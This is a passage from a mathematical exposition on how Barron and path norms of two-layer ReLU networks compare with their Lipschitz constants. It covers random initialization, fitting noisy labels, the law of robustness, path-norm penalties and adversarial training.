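over a bounded domain. If F is continuous, Barron functions can come as close to the lowest energy as Lipschitz functions can. The reason is that the values and gradients of the smoothed functions stay bounded and converge at almost every point, so their energies converge too. The result also holds when u has prescribed values on the boundary, provided that some Barron function has those values.

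A gap can remain when the energy depends on the worst point of the domain or when F is singular. One of their examples on the interval (0, 1) is

J(u) = ∫ u²/x³ dx + (largest deviation of |u′| from 1).

Lipschitz functions can bring this energy as close to 0 as we like. A sawtooth with slopes of ±1 makes the second term zero, and the first term stays small if the teeth get smaller towards x = 0. If neighbouring teeth meet at the points 1/(n + 1)^0.1 for n = 0, 1, 2, …, the energy is below 0.0004.

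The energy of a Barron function is never below 1. The function's slope has bounded variation, so it has a limit as x approaches 0. If that limit were a nonzero α, u² would be about α²x² near 0, and the first term of the energy would be infinite. The slope therefore approaches 0, so the deviation of |u′| from 1 approaches 1, and the energy is at least 1. The zero function has energy exactly 1, so it minimizes the energy among Barron functions.

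In this example, the best functions in both classes are close to zero. In a second example from Rezaei and Wojtowytsch, where the energy is singular at x = 0 but has no worst-point term, the best functions also differ in shape. Lipschitz functions with nearly minimal energy are again fine sawtooths close to zero, while any Barron function with finite energy must behave like the line u = x near x = 0.

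The third example is a simplified model of a thin ring-shaped sheet with its edges held in place. Its energy increases with bending, stretching and the length of any folds. A circular fold near the middle of the ring adds little energy, but a Barron function of two variables can fold only along entire straight lines. For a ring with inner radius 14 and outer radius 15, and suitable material constants, every Barron function has at least about 1.3% more energy than the best alternative. A second hidden layer is enough to produce the circular fold, as it was for the flat-topped bump, because the fold depends only on |x|.

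### Networks with random weights

Sawtooths and bumps are special constructions. A randomly initialized network is not designed to be difficult, so it shows how large the gap between the bound and the true sensitivity is at the start of training.

Take m neurons with d inputs, and draw the weights from normal distributions with mean 0, with variance 2/m for the input weights and 1 for the output weights. This is a version of a common initialization. The Euclidean length of each w is then about √(2d/m), and |a| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 on average. Adding up m neurons gives an ℓ2 path norm of about

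m × 0.8 × √(2d/m) ≈ 1.13√(md).

At a given input, about half of the neurons are active, and the gradient is the sum of their vectors aw. Because the output weights have random signs, most of these terms cancel, as in a random walk. Each coordinate of the gradient is a sum of about m/2 terms, each with variance 2/m, so it has variance 1, and the gradient's length is about √d. The path norm is larger by a factor of 1.13√m, and the factor is the same in ℓ∞.

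| Random network with 784 inputs and 10,000 neurons | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at a typical input | 28 | 630 |
| Layer product | 180 | 78,000 |
| Path norm | 3,160 | 70,600 |

For wide networks, Dirksen and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the ℓp Lipschitz constant that match up to a constant factor for every p from 2 to ∞. These bounds have the same order as the typical gradient, so the network is not much steeper at its steepest point than at a typical input. For p below 2, the constant stays at order √d although the typical gradient is smaller in the dual norm, so the constant exceeds the sensitivity at a typical input.

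The path norm of a random network therefore exceeds its Lipschitz constant by a factor of order √m. Widening the network increases the path norm but does not change the order of the true constant. For ℓ2, the layer product in the table is about 17 times smaller than the path norm, because the spectral norm depends on the neurons' directions. The layer product has no such advantage for ℓ∞.

In a random network, the entire factor √m comes from the gap between the seminorm and the Lipschitz constant. The path norm is in general only an upper bound on the function's norm, but with probability 1 the neurons all have different creases, so no other choice of neurons represents the same function on the whole input space with a smaller path norm. The path norm without biases therefore equals the seminorm. On a bounded domain, the function's norm may be somewhat smaller than the path norm, because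 all neurons whose creases miss the domain can be merged into one linear function.

In very wide networks, a tiny change in the function can remove nearly all of its norm. Suppose we average the neurons instead of adding them, as E and Wojtowytsch do, and draw all weights with variance 1. With d inputs and m neurons, the path norm stays near 0.8√d for any m, or about 22 for 784 inputs. The size of the gradient at a given input shrinks as √(d/(2m)), to about 0.2 for 10,000 neurons. The infinitely wide limit is the zero function, which has norm 0.

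## Why fitting noisy labels makes the bound weak

Training replaces the random initial weights, but the norm can still be large if the network fits noisy labels. Any function that fits n random labels has a Barron norm of at least order √n, however many neurons we use, while its true Lipschitz constant can be far smaller.

### The norm needed to fit random labels

Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ of Euclidean length 1 and choose each label yᵢ, either 1 or −1, by tossing a coin. Suppose f fits every label, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Each product yᵢf(xᵢ) is then 1, and writing f as an integral of neurons gives

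n = Σ yᵢ f(xᵢ) = ∫ a Σ yᵢ σ(w·xᵢ + b) dπ(a, w, b).

Let M be the largest value of |Σ yᵢ σ(w·xᵢ + b)| over neurons with ‖w‖ + |b| = 1. The integral is at most M times the average of |a|(‖w‖ + |b|), and taking the infimum over π gives n ≤ M‖f‖. A function with a small norm can therefore fit the labels only if some single neuron matches them well.

Even the best single neuron correlates only weakly with random labels. Without the ReLU, the sum would be w·S + bT, where S = Σ yᵢxᵢ and T = Σ yᵢ, and its maximum would be at most √(‖S‖² + T²). The labels are independent, so the cross terms in ‖S‖² average to zero and ‖S‖² has expected value n. T² also has expected value n, so the expected maximum is at most √(2n). Applying the ReLU at most doubles this bound, by the contraction lemma, a standard result about random signs. So the expected value of M is at most 2√(2n), or about 2.83√n, and the smallest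 norm that fits the labels is on average at least √n/2.83.

For n = 10,000 this is 35. Changing one label changes M by at most 2, so M is rarely far from its expected value, and for at least 99% of labelings the norm must be at least √n/6, or about 17. The argument does not depend on the number of neurons.

The expected value of M/n is the Rademacher complexity of the Barron functions with norm at most 1. If the inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and the weights are measured in ℓ1, the bound of E and colleagues that we used for unseen data therefore implies that a function that fits random labels must have norm at least √n / (2√(2 ln(2d))), up to the same random variation.

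Leaving the biases out of the norm changes the lower bound only by a constant factor. On the unit ball, a neuron with b > ‖w‖ is active everywhere, so lowering b to ‖w‖ changes f only by an additive constant. A neuron with b < −‖w‖ is zero everywhere and can be dropped. Up to an additive constant, we can then represent f using only neurons with |b| ≤ ‖w‖, with a norm at most twice the seminorm. If half of the labels are 1 and half are −1, the additive constant cancels in Σ yᵢf(xᵢ), so the seminorm must also be of order √n.

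### What this does to the certified radius

If f classifies every training input correctly, the certified radius at xᵢ is yᵢf(xᵢ)/‖f‖. However the scores are scaled, the average of these radii is at most M/n, which is typically below 2.83/√n. For 10,000 random unit vectors in high dimension, this limits the average certified radius to about 0.028. But the vectors are about 1.41 apart, so a suitable classifier could have a radius of about 0.7 at each.

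For ℓ∞ perturbations of images with 784 pixels, the corresponding limit is 0.031 for 60,000 random labels, almost equal to the usual test perturbation of 8/255. For a million labels it is 0.0077, about 2/255. These are the largest radii that the norm could certify. A particular network may have a much larger norm than it needs, which would make its certified radius smaller.

Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, apply the same argument to approximate fitting. They show that, for some data, even a mean squared error of ½, half that of the zero function, requires a total weight of at least √n/8. They also show that √n is the right order, up to logarithmic factors. If the inputs are unit vectors with inner products of order 1/√d and n is at most polynomial in d, about n/d neurons with a total weight of order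 √n can approximately fit arbitrary bounded labels.

Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues use a special construction for their network because an older method, due to Eric Baum, can require large weights. Baum's method picks out d data points at a time with a pair of closely spaced parallel creases. Its ReLU version fits the labels exactly with about 4n/d neurons, but Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues calculate that its total weight on random data is at least of order n²/√d, because the narrow gap between the creases requires steep neurons.

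### One neuron for each data point

A network can also have a large norm without being steep anywhere on the unit ball. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, give each data point its own neuron:

f(x) = Σ 10 yᵢ σ(xᵢ·x − 0.9).

The inputs are again unit vectors, and we assume that no two of them have an inner product above 0.62. In high dimension, random directions almost always satisfy this assumption. For 10,000 random directions in 784 dimensions, the probability that at least one pair violates it is below 10⁻⁵⁷.

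- **Fit.** At the data point xⱼ, its own neuron contributes 10yⱼ(1 − 0.9) = yⱼ. The other neurons are inactive there, since xᵢ·xⱼ is below 0.9.
- **Active neurons.** If neurons i and j were both active at a point x of the unit ball, (xᵢ + xⱼ)·x would exceed 1.8, and so would the length of xᵢ + xⱼ. The square of that length is 2 + 2xᵢ·xⱼ, so xᵢ·xⱼ would have to exceed 0.62. At most one neuron is therefore active at any point.
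- **Lipschitz constant.** The gradient is either zero or 10yᵢxᵢ, which has length 10. The unit ball is convex, so the Lipschitz constant there is 10.
- **Path norm.** Each neuron contributes |a|‖w‖ = 10, for a total of 10n. With the biases the total is 19n.

With n = 10,000, every training input has a score of ±1. The Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of 0.1 around each input, while the path norm of 100,000 certifies a radius of only 0.00001. The inputs lie on the surface of the ball, but the radius of 0.1 also covers perturbations that move them off the surface. A shift of less than 0.1 keeps the input's own neuron active, and the shifted input's inner product with any other xᵢ is at most 0.72, which is too small to activate the neuron for that xᵢ.

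Because the n creases are all separate, no other choice of neurons gives a smaller value, so the seminorm of f on the unit ball is exactly 10n. The gap between the bound and the actual Lipschitz constant comes entirely from inactive neurons.

### Wider networks, smaller slopes and larger norms

Since 10n is far above the minimum of order √n, other functions must fit the same labels with a much smaller norm. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, which requires d ≥ n, the linear function w·x with w = Σ yᵢxᵢ fits every label. Its seminorm and Lipschitz constant are both √n, or 100 for 10,000 labels. Its norm is then a thousand times smaller than that of the one-neuron-per-point network, but it is ten times as steep.

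Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also describe networks between these two extremes. We divide the data into k groups of n/k points with the same label and give each group one neuron, ±2σ(w·x − ½), where w is the sum of the group's points. Each w has length √(n/k), so the path norm is 2k√(n/k) = 2√(nk).

The vectors w are orthogonal, so at any point x of the unit ball, fewer than 4n/k of them satisfy w·x > ½. Each active neuron has a gradient of length 2√(n/k), and these gradients are orthogonal, so their sum has length below 4n/k. For random unit vectors, which are only nearly orthogonal, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj prove a similar bound of order n log(d)/k, provided k is at least of order n log(n)/d.

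| Fit of 10,000 random labels | Lipschitz constant on the unit ball | Path norm | Radius from the Lipschitz constant | Radius from the path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 neurons, ten points each | below 40 | 6,325 | 0.025 | 0.00016 |
| 10,000 neurons, one point each | 10 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

In these three examples, adding neurons lowers the function's Lipschitz constant but raises its norm, so ranking the functions by norm reverses their order by Lipschitz constant.

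### The law of robustness

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that if a two-layer network with k neurons fits n random labels on random unit vectors in ℝ^d, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/k), for any Lipschitz activation function and any weights. About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, but the constant would then be at least of order √d. Keeping it at order 1 would require about one neuron per data point.

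They proved this for the ℓ2 layer product in place of the Lipschitz constant, for networks without biases. With output weights a and input weight matrix W, the norm argument and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

√n ≤ Σ |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ ≤ √k · ‖a‖ · (spectral norm of W),

up to a constant. Dividing by √k gives the conjectured rate. The minimum layer product thus falls as the network gets wider, while the minimum path norm does not. For the one-neuron-per-point network with orthogonal inputs, the layer product is 10√n = 1,000, a hundred times smaller than the path norm and still a hundred times the true constant.

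For the true Lipschitz constant, they proved a lower bound of order √(d/k), which matches the conjecture when n is about d. A network with k neurons depends on the input only through the k numbers w·x, so it sees only the input's projection onto the span of the k weight vectors. This projection shrinks a typical difference between two data points to about √(k/d) of its length. The output must still change by 2 between points with opposite labels, so the network must be steep within that span. They also proved the conjectured rate for polynomial activations when the network has close to the minimum number of neurons needed to fit the data.

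In experiments where ReLU networks were trained on 100 to 2,000 random labels, the largest gradient found at 1,000 random points grew roughly in proportion to √(n/k). This supports the conjecture but doesn't fully test it, because sampled gradients can miss the steepest point.

### Proofs with limits on the weights

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a much more general law in 2021. It covers any class of functions with p parameters of at most polynomial size, as long as small parameter changes have a limited effect on the output. If such a function fits the data with a mean squared error at least ε below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order ε√(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so for these networks the lower bound is of order ε√(n/k), up to the same factors.

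The proof requires isoperimetry, a property of the input distribution that makes Lipschitz functions nearly constant in high dimension. The probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by at least t must be at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a fixed constant. With L = 1, c = 1 and d = 784, fewer than one input in a million gives an output more than 0.2 from the average.

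Such a function, if chosen before the labels, matches random labels with probability about exp(−nd/L²), up to constants in the exponent. A class with p parameters of polynomial size contains roughly exp(p log(nd)) distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p log(nd) is at least of order nd/L², and solving for L gives the law. This count requires a limit on parameter size, because a single unbounded parameter could encode a choice among all Lipschitz functions.

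Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, derive a bound directly from Rademacher complexity. For networks without biases whose output weights have length at most A and whose input weight vectors have length at most B, it is

L ≥ (c/AB)√(n/k), with c ≈ 0.007.

The theorem is presented as resolving the conjecture for bounded weights, but its bound never exceeds a constant. The path norm of a network in this class is at most AB√k, and fitting random labels requires a path norm of order √n. So if a network in the class fits the labels, AB must be at least of order √(n/k), which cancels the other factor in the bound. If A and B are fixed and k is much smaller than n, the theorem is vacuously true because no network in the class fits the labels.

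### Other input distributions

Images need not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the condition and prove a bound of order ε√(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded set and any norm. They describe it as a proof of the conjecture under polynomial weights, but p is the number of parameters, while the conjecture uses the number of neurons, k. A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so their bound is smaller than √(n/k) by a factor of about √d.

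The bound also has the same weakness as Husain and Balle's. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, notes that fitting below the noise level takes about nε² parameters in any case. With at least that many parameters, ε√(n/p) is at most of order 1, up to logarithms. The factor d from isoperimetry makes the law informative. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), L must be below √(d/c) for isoperimetry to improve on the concentration that holds for every bounded function.

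Peter shows that concentration with exponential tails, a weaker condition than Gaussian tails, is enough. This covers, for example, products of Laplace distributions, which do not satisfy isoperimetry. The law then keeps its usual rate if the number of parameters times a logarithm is at most about 61n. Beyond that the bound becomes weaker, and for some of these distributions this weakening is unavoidable.

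Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order εn^(1/d) that holds for every function, with any number of parameters, because with enough data in a bounded space, some points with noisy labels must lie close together. For n = 60,000 images of d = 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is only 1.014.

### Arbitrary weights

The original conjecture put no limit on the weights. In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to one logarithmic factor for every continuous piecewise linear activation, which includes ReLU. With k ReLU neurons and an error at least ε below the noise level, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order

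ε √(n / ((k + 1) log(C(k + 1)nd/ε))),

where C is a constant. The inputs must come from the uniform distribution on the unit sphere in at least three dimensions, or from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d per coordinate and d at least of order log n.

The proof counts functions instead of weights. Neurons with enormous weights can cancel each other's creases only if those creases lie on the same hyperplane, so we first merge the neurons that share a crease. When we cross one crease away from the others, the slope of f jumps by exactly that crease's weight α. The slopes on both sides lie between −L and L, so |α| is at most 2L. A limit on the Lipschitz constant therefore limits all the weights that matter, and the earlier counting argument applies.

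This also limits how loose the Barron bound can be for a finite network. On a ball, Shmalo writes the function as the sum of a linear part, a constant and at most k neurons with distinct creases. The neurons' total weight is at most 2Lk, and the linear part's slope is at most L(1 + 2k), so the seminorm is at most (4k + 1)L. The network with one neuron per point has a seminorm of kL, about a quarter of this limit.

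This argument fails for activations that are not piecewise linear, because two large smooth neurons can nearly cancel each other everywhere. Shmalo gives other proofs for very narrow networks that exactly fit random ±1 labels on the sphere.

| Activation | Neurons | What Shmalo proves |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous piecewise linear | Any number | The conjectured rate, up to one logarithm |
| Any Lipschitz function | 1 | The conjectured rate without a logarithm, for d up to about n/log n |
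| Any Lipschitz function | 2 | The same, for d up to about n/log(nd) |
| Any Lipschitz function | 3 | The same, if d is also at least of order log(nd) |
| Any Lipschitz function | 4 or more | The conjectured rate only for slowly growing widths and a limited range of d |

For ReLU, it is still unknown whether the logarithm is necessary at widths between one neuron and about n. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the restriction to two layers is essential by constructing three-layer networks, with weights of unlimited size, that violate the law.

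All these results are lower bounds, so they do not guarantee that a wide network has a small Lipschitz constant. Shmalo constructs a network with 2n neurons and a constant below 5 on the sphere, but whether k neurons can reach √(n/k) when k is much smaller than n is still unknown. He also trained networks on 192 random labels in 24 dimensions while penalizing the path norm. The largest gradient he found was 5.52 with 24 neurons and 4.75 with 384, while the lower bound √(n/k) fell from 2.83 to 0.71. He did not run the training to its minimum, but the result is what we would expect if minimizing the path norm and minimizing the Lipschitz constant lead to different functions.

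### When only some labels are wrong

The √n bound depends on the labels being noisy. If the labels come from a fixed function with Barron norm 10, that function fits any number of them, so fitting them never requires a norm above 10.

For a mixture, let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label given the input. We can repeat the norm argument using each label's deviation from its expected value instead of the label itself. Fitting every label then requires a norm of at least about σ√n/5.7. The constant is larger here because the proof needs an extra step. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If these errors were random flips of ±1 labels, σ would be 0.36 and the minimum norm would be about 6 for 10,000 examples and 15 for 60,000. The minimum still grows with √n, but at these sizes it rules out few useful certificates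 on its own.

A network that uses a separate neuron to fit each wrong label can have a seminorm far larger than the minimum needed to fit the data. Suppose each input is a unit vector in 784 dimensions whose first coordinate is ½ or −½ and whose remaining coordinates point in a random direction, and the correct label is the sign of the first coordinate. The function 2x₁ fits every correct label with a seminorm of 2, which certifies a radius of ½. If 330 of 10,000 labels are flipped, we can fit them by adding a neuron at each mislabeled input, as in the one-neuron-per-point network but with output weight ±20, which changes the score there from 1 to −1 or the reverse.

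Fitting the 330 wrong labels raises the seminorm to about 6,600 and lowers the certified radius to 0.00015 at every input, including the 9,670 with correct labels. At the correctly labeled inputs, the true radius is almost certainly still at least 0.45, because the added neurons are inactive nearby. The function 2x₁, which does not fit the wrong labels, has a seminorm of 2. The law of robustness does not apply to 2x₁, because its training error is no lower than the noise level.

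## What training does to the norm and to robustness

Functions like 2x₁ have a small norm because they don't fit the wrong labels. Whether training finds such a function depends on the loss, the penalty we add and when we stop training. Even when training keeps the norm small, the network can be less robust than one with a larger norm.

### How fast the norm can grow

Gradient flow is an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. E and Wojtowytsch give a theorem that the Barron norm of a two-layer network grows at most in proportion to training time under gradient flow. Let N(t) be the average of a² + ‖w‖² + b² over the neurons at time t, and let R(t) be the loss, which is never negative.

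The loss falls at a rate equal to the neurons' mean squared speed, and it can fall by at most R(0) in total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the root-mean-square distance that the neurons have moved by time t is therefore at most √(tR(0)). This gives

√N(t) ≤ √N(0) + √(tR(0)), and so N(t) ≤ 2(N(0) + tR(0)).

The inequality used for weight decay shows that the Barron norm is at most N(t)/2, and therefore at most N(0) + tR(0), up to a constant that depends on how we measure the weights.

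In the long run the norm grows more slowly than the training time t, because how far the neurons can move after any time T depends on how much the loss can still decrease, and this amount shrinks to zero as T grows. The theorem also implies that gradient flow needs a time of at least order √n to fit n random labels, since fitting them takes a norm of order √n.

Weight decay replaces this slow growth with a fixed limit. Suppose we add λ times half the sum of squared weights to the loss. Gradient flow never increases the penalized loss, so half the sum of squares is at most its starting value plus R(0)/λ, where R(0) is the initial loss without the penalty. The Barron seminorm has the same upper bound. If training finds the exact minimum and some function with seminorm 10 has a loss of 0.01, the minimizer's seminorm is at most 10 + 0.01/λ, or 20 for λ = 0.001. These limits apply to the seminorm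 that measures w in the ℓ2 norm, which does not match an ℓ∞ adversary.

### Penalizing the path norm directly

Latorre and colleagues avoided this mismatch in 2020 by penalizing the path norm with w measured in ℓ1. Ordinary gradient descent works badly here because the penalty has kinks wherever a weight is zero. They therefore alternated a gradient step on the loss alone with a proximal step, which moves the weights to a nearby point with a smaller path norm.

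The proximal step treats each neuron separately. Suppose the gradient step has produced an output weight x and input weights y₁, …, y_d. Let τ be the step size times the strength of the penalty. We look for new weights v and w that minimize

½(v − x)² + ½ Σ (wⱼ − yⱼ)² + τ|v| Σ |wⱼ|.

The signs of the weights do not change, so we can work with absolute values. At a minimum,

|wⱼ| = max(0, |yⱼ| − τ|v|) and |v| = max(0, |x| − τ Σ |wⱼ|).

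All input weights shrink by the same amount, and those that would cross zero become exactly zero. The survivors are therefore the s largest for some s, and if we know s we can solve for v:

|v| = (|x| − τ × sum of the s largest |yⱼ|) / (1 − sτ²).

To find s, Latorre and colleagues sort the input weights and use a binary search for the largest s that leaves v and all s surviving input weights positive. This takes on the order of d log d operations.

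For example, take x = 2, y = (3, −4, 0.1) and τ = 0.1. With s = 3, the formula gives |v| = 1.33, but the smallest input weight would shrink by 0.133 and become negative. With s = 2, we get v = 1.33 and w = (2.87, −3.87, 0), which has two nonzero input weights, consistent with s = 2. The neuron's path norm falls from 14.2 to 8.9, and one connection disappears. Weight decay would have shrunk all the weights by the same factor and left the connection in place.

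If τ is below 1/√d, the problem has only one solution. For larger τ, setting v to zero can be better than any of these candidates, so we have to compare it with the best of them. Latorre and colleagues also prove that a neuron with a nonzero output weight has at most 1/τ² nonzero input weights.

They tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), using networks with 200 hidden neurons. They compared it with an ℓ1 penalty on all weights and with Parseval networks, which set a hard limit on each layer's norm (here the ℓ∞ norm). For each method, they trained six networks for 20 epochs at every combination of 41 penalty strengths and eight learning rates. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and returns to the allowed ball if the step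 leaves it. The attack ran for 40 steps, with ℓ∞ sizes from 0.05 to 0.3.

The ℓ1 penalty, the path-norm penalty and the Parseval limits could all match the best error on clean images. Under attack, the ℓ1 penalty did clearly worse than the other two, and the path-norm penalty had only a "slight advantage" over the Parseval limits. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, the path-norm penalty did not easily produce networks that were both accurate and sparse.

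The small difference from Parseval networks is not surprising. For a ReLU network with one output, rescaling can make the ℓ∞ layer product equal to the path norm, so limits on the two layers allow exactly the same functions as a limit on the path norm. The methods differ only in how they search among these functions. In the experiments, the equivalence is only approximate because the networks had ten outputs and the method is designed for smooth activations.

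For deeper networks, Latorre and colleagues suggested penalizing the path norm of each pair of consecutive layers, but left this to future work. The best certified networks of 2026, such as LipNeXt, instead limit each layer's Lipschitz constant separately.

### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training, the most common defence, does not penalize the weights. At each step it perturbs the training inputs to maximize the loss and then updates the network on the perturbed inputs. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Krasnopolskyi, Garreau and Bungert relate a variant of this method to the Barron seminorm. The variant minimizes

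average loss + average harmful change + λ · ½ Σ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²).

Each training input has label 0 or 1. The harmful change at an input is the most a perturbation of size up to ε can raise the score if the label is 0, or lower it if the label is 1.

For the absolute loss |f(x) − y| and scores between 0 and 1, the first two terms sum to the loss under attack. If the label is 0, the loss is f(x), and the attack raises it to the largest score within ε of x. If the label is 1, the loss is 1 − f(x), and the attack replaces f(x) with the smallest score within ε of x. In both cases the loss increases by the harmful change. For cross-entropy, the variant differs from ordinary adversarial training.

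For small ε, the harmful change is about ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so the second term penalizes the average slope at the training inputs. A Lipschitz constant depends on the slope at the steepest point, which only the weight decay term limits.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples n and the number of neurons m grow while ε and λ shrink to zero. It requires three conditions on their rates:

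- (log n)^(3/2) / (ε√n) → 0, so that sampling error is small compared with the penalty.
- 1/(ε√m) → 0, so that the error from using finitely many neurons is small too.
- λ/ε → α for some positive, finite α, so that both penalties continue to matter.

Then, with probability 1, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that minimizes

average of ‖∇f(x)‖∗ + α[f]

among all Barron functions with the lowest possible expected loss, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. A function with the lowest possible expected loss is called a Bayes classifier. The distance between the networks and the limit is measured by their average absolute difference. The theorem also requires a Lipschitz loss, continuous densities for the two classes on a bounded domain, and the existence of a Barron function that reaches the lowest loss.

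Setting m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) meets the conditions. For n = 50,000 examples, ε is then about 7/255, close to the usual test perturbation. But the quantity in the first condition is still 5.9 at this n, and it falls below 0.1 only when n reaches about 10²¹. The theorem therefore describes a tendency and gives no error estimate for real training sets.

### What the penalties can choose between

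Both penalties vanish in the limit, so they affect only the choice between functions with the same expected loss. The number of such functions depends on the loss function.

With cross-entropy, at most one function minimizes the expected loss. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the score, so if two different functions both had the lowest expected loss, their average would have a lower one. The limit as ε goes to zero is then the same for every attack norm. Any effect of adversarial training with cross-entropy must come from ε being nonzero and the data being finite.

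With the absolute loss, the best score is 1 wherever label 1 is more likely and 0 wherever label 0 is more likely. Where both are equally likely, any score between 0 and 1 is equally good. A Barron function is Lipschitz and can't jump from 0 to 1, so the theorem applies only if the two regions are separated by a band where both labels are exactly equally likely. Inside the band, the penalties determine how the score rises from 0 to 1.

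For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is ℓ1, which tends to favour sparse gradients, where most entries are zero. Suppose a linear score w·x has to rise by 1 when the input changes by (3, 4). The weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm are (0.12, 0.16), which use both inputs and have an ℓ1 norm of 0.28. The weights (0, 0.25) achieve the same rise with an ℓ1 norm of 0.25, because they use only the input that changes more. Under ℓ2 attacks the weights (0.12, 0.16) are better, with an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 instead of 0.25.

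The preference disappears if both inputs change equally. Lunk and colleagues illustrate their theory with labeled points in a square. The labels are random in a smaller central square, which the decision boundary has to cross between two opposite corners. The boundary had long stretches parallel to the axes after training against ℓ∞ attacks and was roughly diagonal after training against ℓ2 attacks.

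We can compare the two shapes by multiplying each stretch's length by the dual norm of the unit vector at right angles to it, which is proportional to the average gradient norm of a score that rises sharply at the boundary. If the central square has side 1, the diagonal costs √2 × √2 = 2 in ℓ1, and a path along two sides also costs 2. The ℓ1 penalty is therefore indifferent. In ℓ2, the diagonal costs only 1.41 and wins. The theory thus explains the diagonal, but something else must have produced the axis-parallel stretches, perhaps the finite ε or the seminorm. (The label probabilities in this example also jump at the edges of the regions, which the theorem does not allow.)

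### Gradients of trained image classifiers

Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients in deep networks, which the theorem does not cover. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of ε and five random seeds each, and used existing ResNet50 models for ImageNet. On both datasets, adversarial training lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of entries below a small threshold, though very few entries were exactly zero. Even small values of ε had these effects, with accuracy on clean images close to that of ordinary training. Larger values improved accuracy under PGD attacks of size 8/255 but reduced clean accuracy.

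To separate sparsity from overall size, they used the Hoyer measure,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1),

for a gradient g with d entries. It is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same magnitude. Multiplying g by a constant does not change it.

For a test closer to the theorem, they trained two-layer networks with 4,096 neurons to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer measure was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the variant. In ResNet18, stronger weight decay also had almost no effect on the Hoyer measure and gave no protection against attacks. Training against ℓ2 attacks improved robustness and reduced the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, but the Hoyer measure stayed the same or fell slightly.

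These results support the link between ℓ∞ attacks and sparsity, but the effect in the two-layer networks is small. A vector of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers has a Hoyer measure of about 0.21, so the gradients of the robust networks are about as sparse as random noise. For a gradient of fixed Euclidean length, raising the Hoyer measure from 0.12 to 0.22 lowers the ℓ1 norm by only 11%.

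On the two-dimensional data, with 100 to 10,000 examples, the variant produced networks whose average gradient norm and sum of squared weights were orders of magnitude smaller than after ordinary training. The ordinary training used no weight decay, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the reduction came from the adversarial term.

Lunk and colleagues list further limits. The proof requires weight decay to shrink at the same rate as ε, but the ResNet experiments kept weight decay fixed. They expect the result to extend to several classes, but two cases remain open: weight decay much weaker than the adversarial term (α = 0), and the original form of adversarial training.

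### When the smallest norm is not the most robust

Common losses favour small norms even without weight decay. With the logistic or exponential loss, gradient flow on a ReLU network keeps enlarging the weights once it has classified every training example correctly, but Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, showed that the direction of the weight vector converges. The limit is the direction of a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for minimising the sum of all squared weights and biases while keeping every training margin at least 1. Every minimum satisfies these conditions, but other points can too.

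Chizat and Bach showed in 2020 that training infinitely wide two-layer networks favours the largest margin relative to the variation norm, a close relative of the Barron norm. The smallest training margin divided by the norm is also the smallest radius that the norm can certify on the training set, so this kind of training tends to maximize that radius. The true distance to the decision boundary can still be much smaller than in other networks that fit the same data.

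Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d inputs of Euclidean length √d, each along its own coordinate axis. Half have label 1 and half have label −1. One network that fits them has a neuron for each example, like the network of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for random labels:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ σ(2xᵢ·x/d − 1).

At each example, only its own neuron is active, and a perturbation has to reach size √d/2 to bring the score to zero.

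The network Σ yᵢ σ(xᵢ·x/d) fits the same labels with input weights half as large and no biases. But at each example, all the other neurons are exactly at their activation threshold. Moving a positive example slightly towards all the negative ones activates d/2 neurons, and a perturbation of size 2√2 in that direction changes the score from 1 to −1 for any d.

Merging all neurons with the same sign reduces the norm further. This leaves two neurons, whose input weights are the sum of the positive examples and the sum of the negative ones, each divided by d. For d = 784, the three networks compare as follows.

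| Network | Path norm without biases | Radius certified by the path norm | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 56 | 0.018 | 14 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 28 | 0.036 | 1.41 |
| Two neurons | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

The least robust network has the largest radius certified by the path norm. That radius is nearly tight, while the certified radius for the most robust network is almost 800 times too small.

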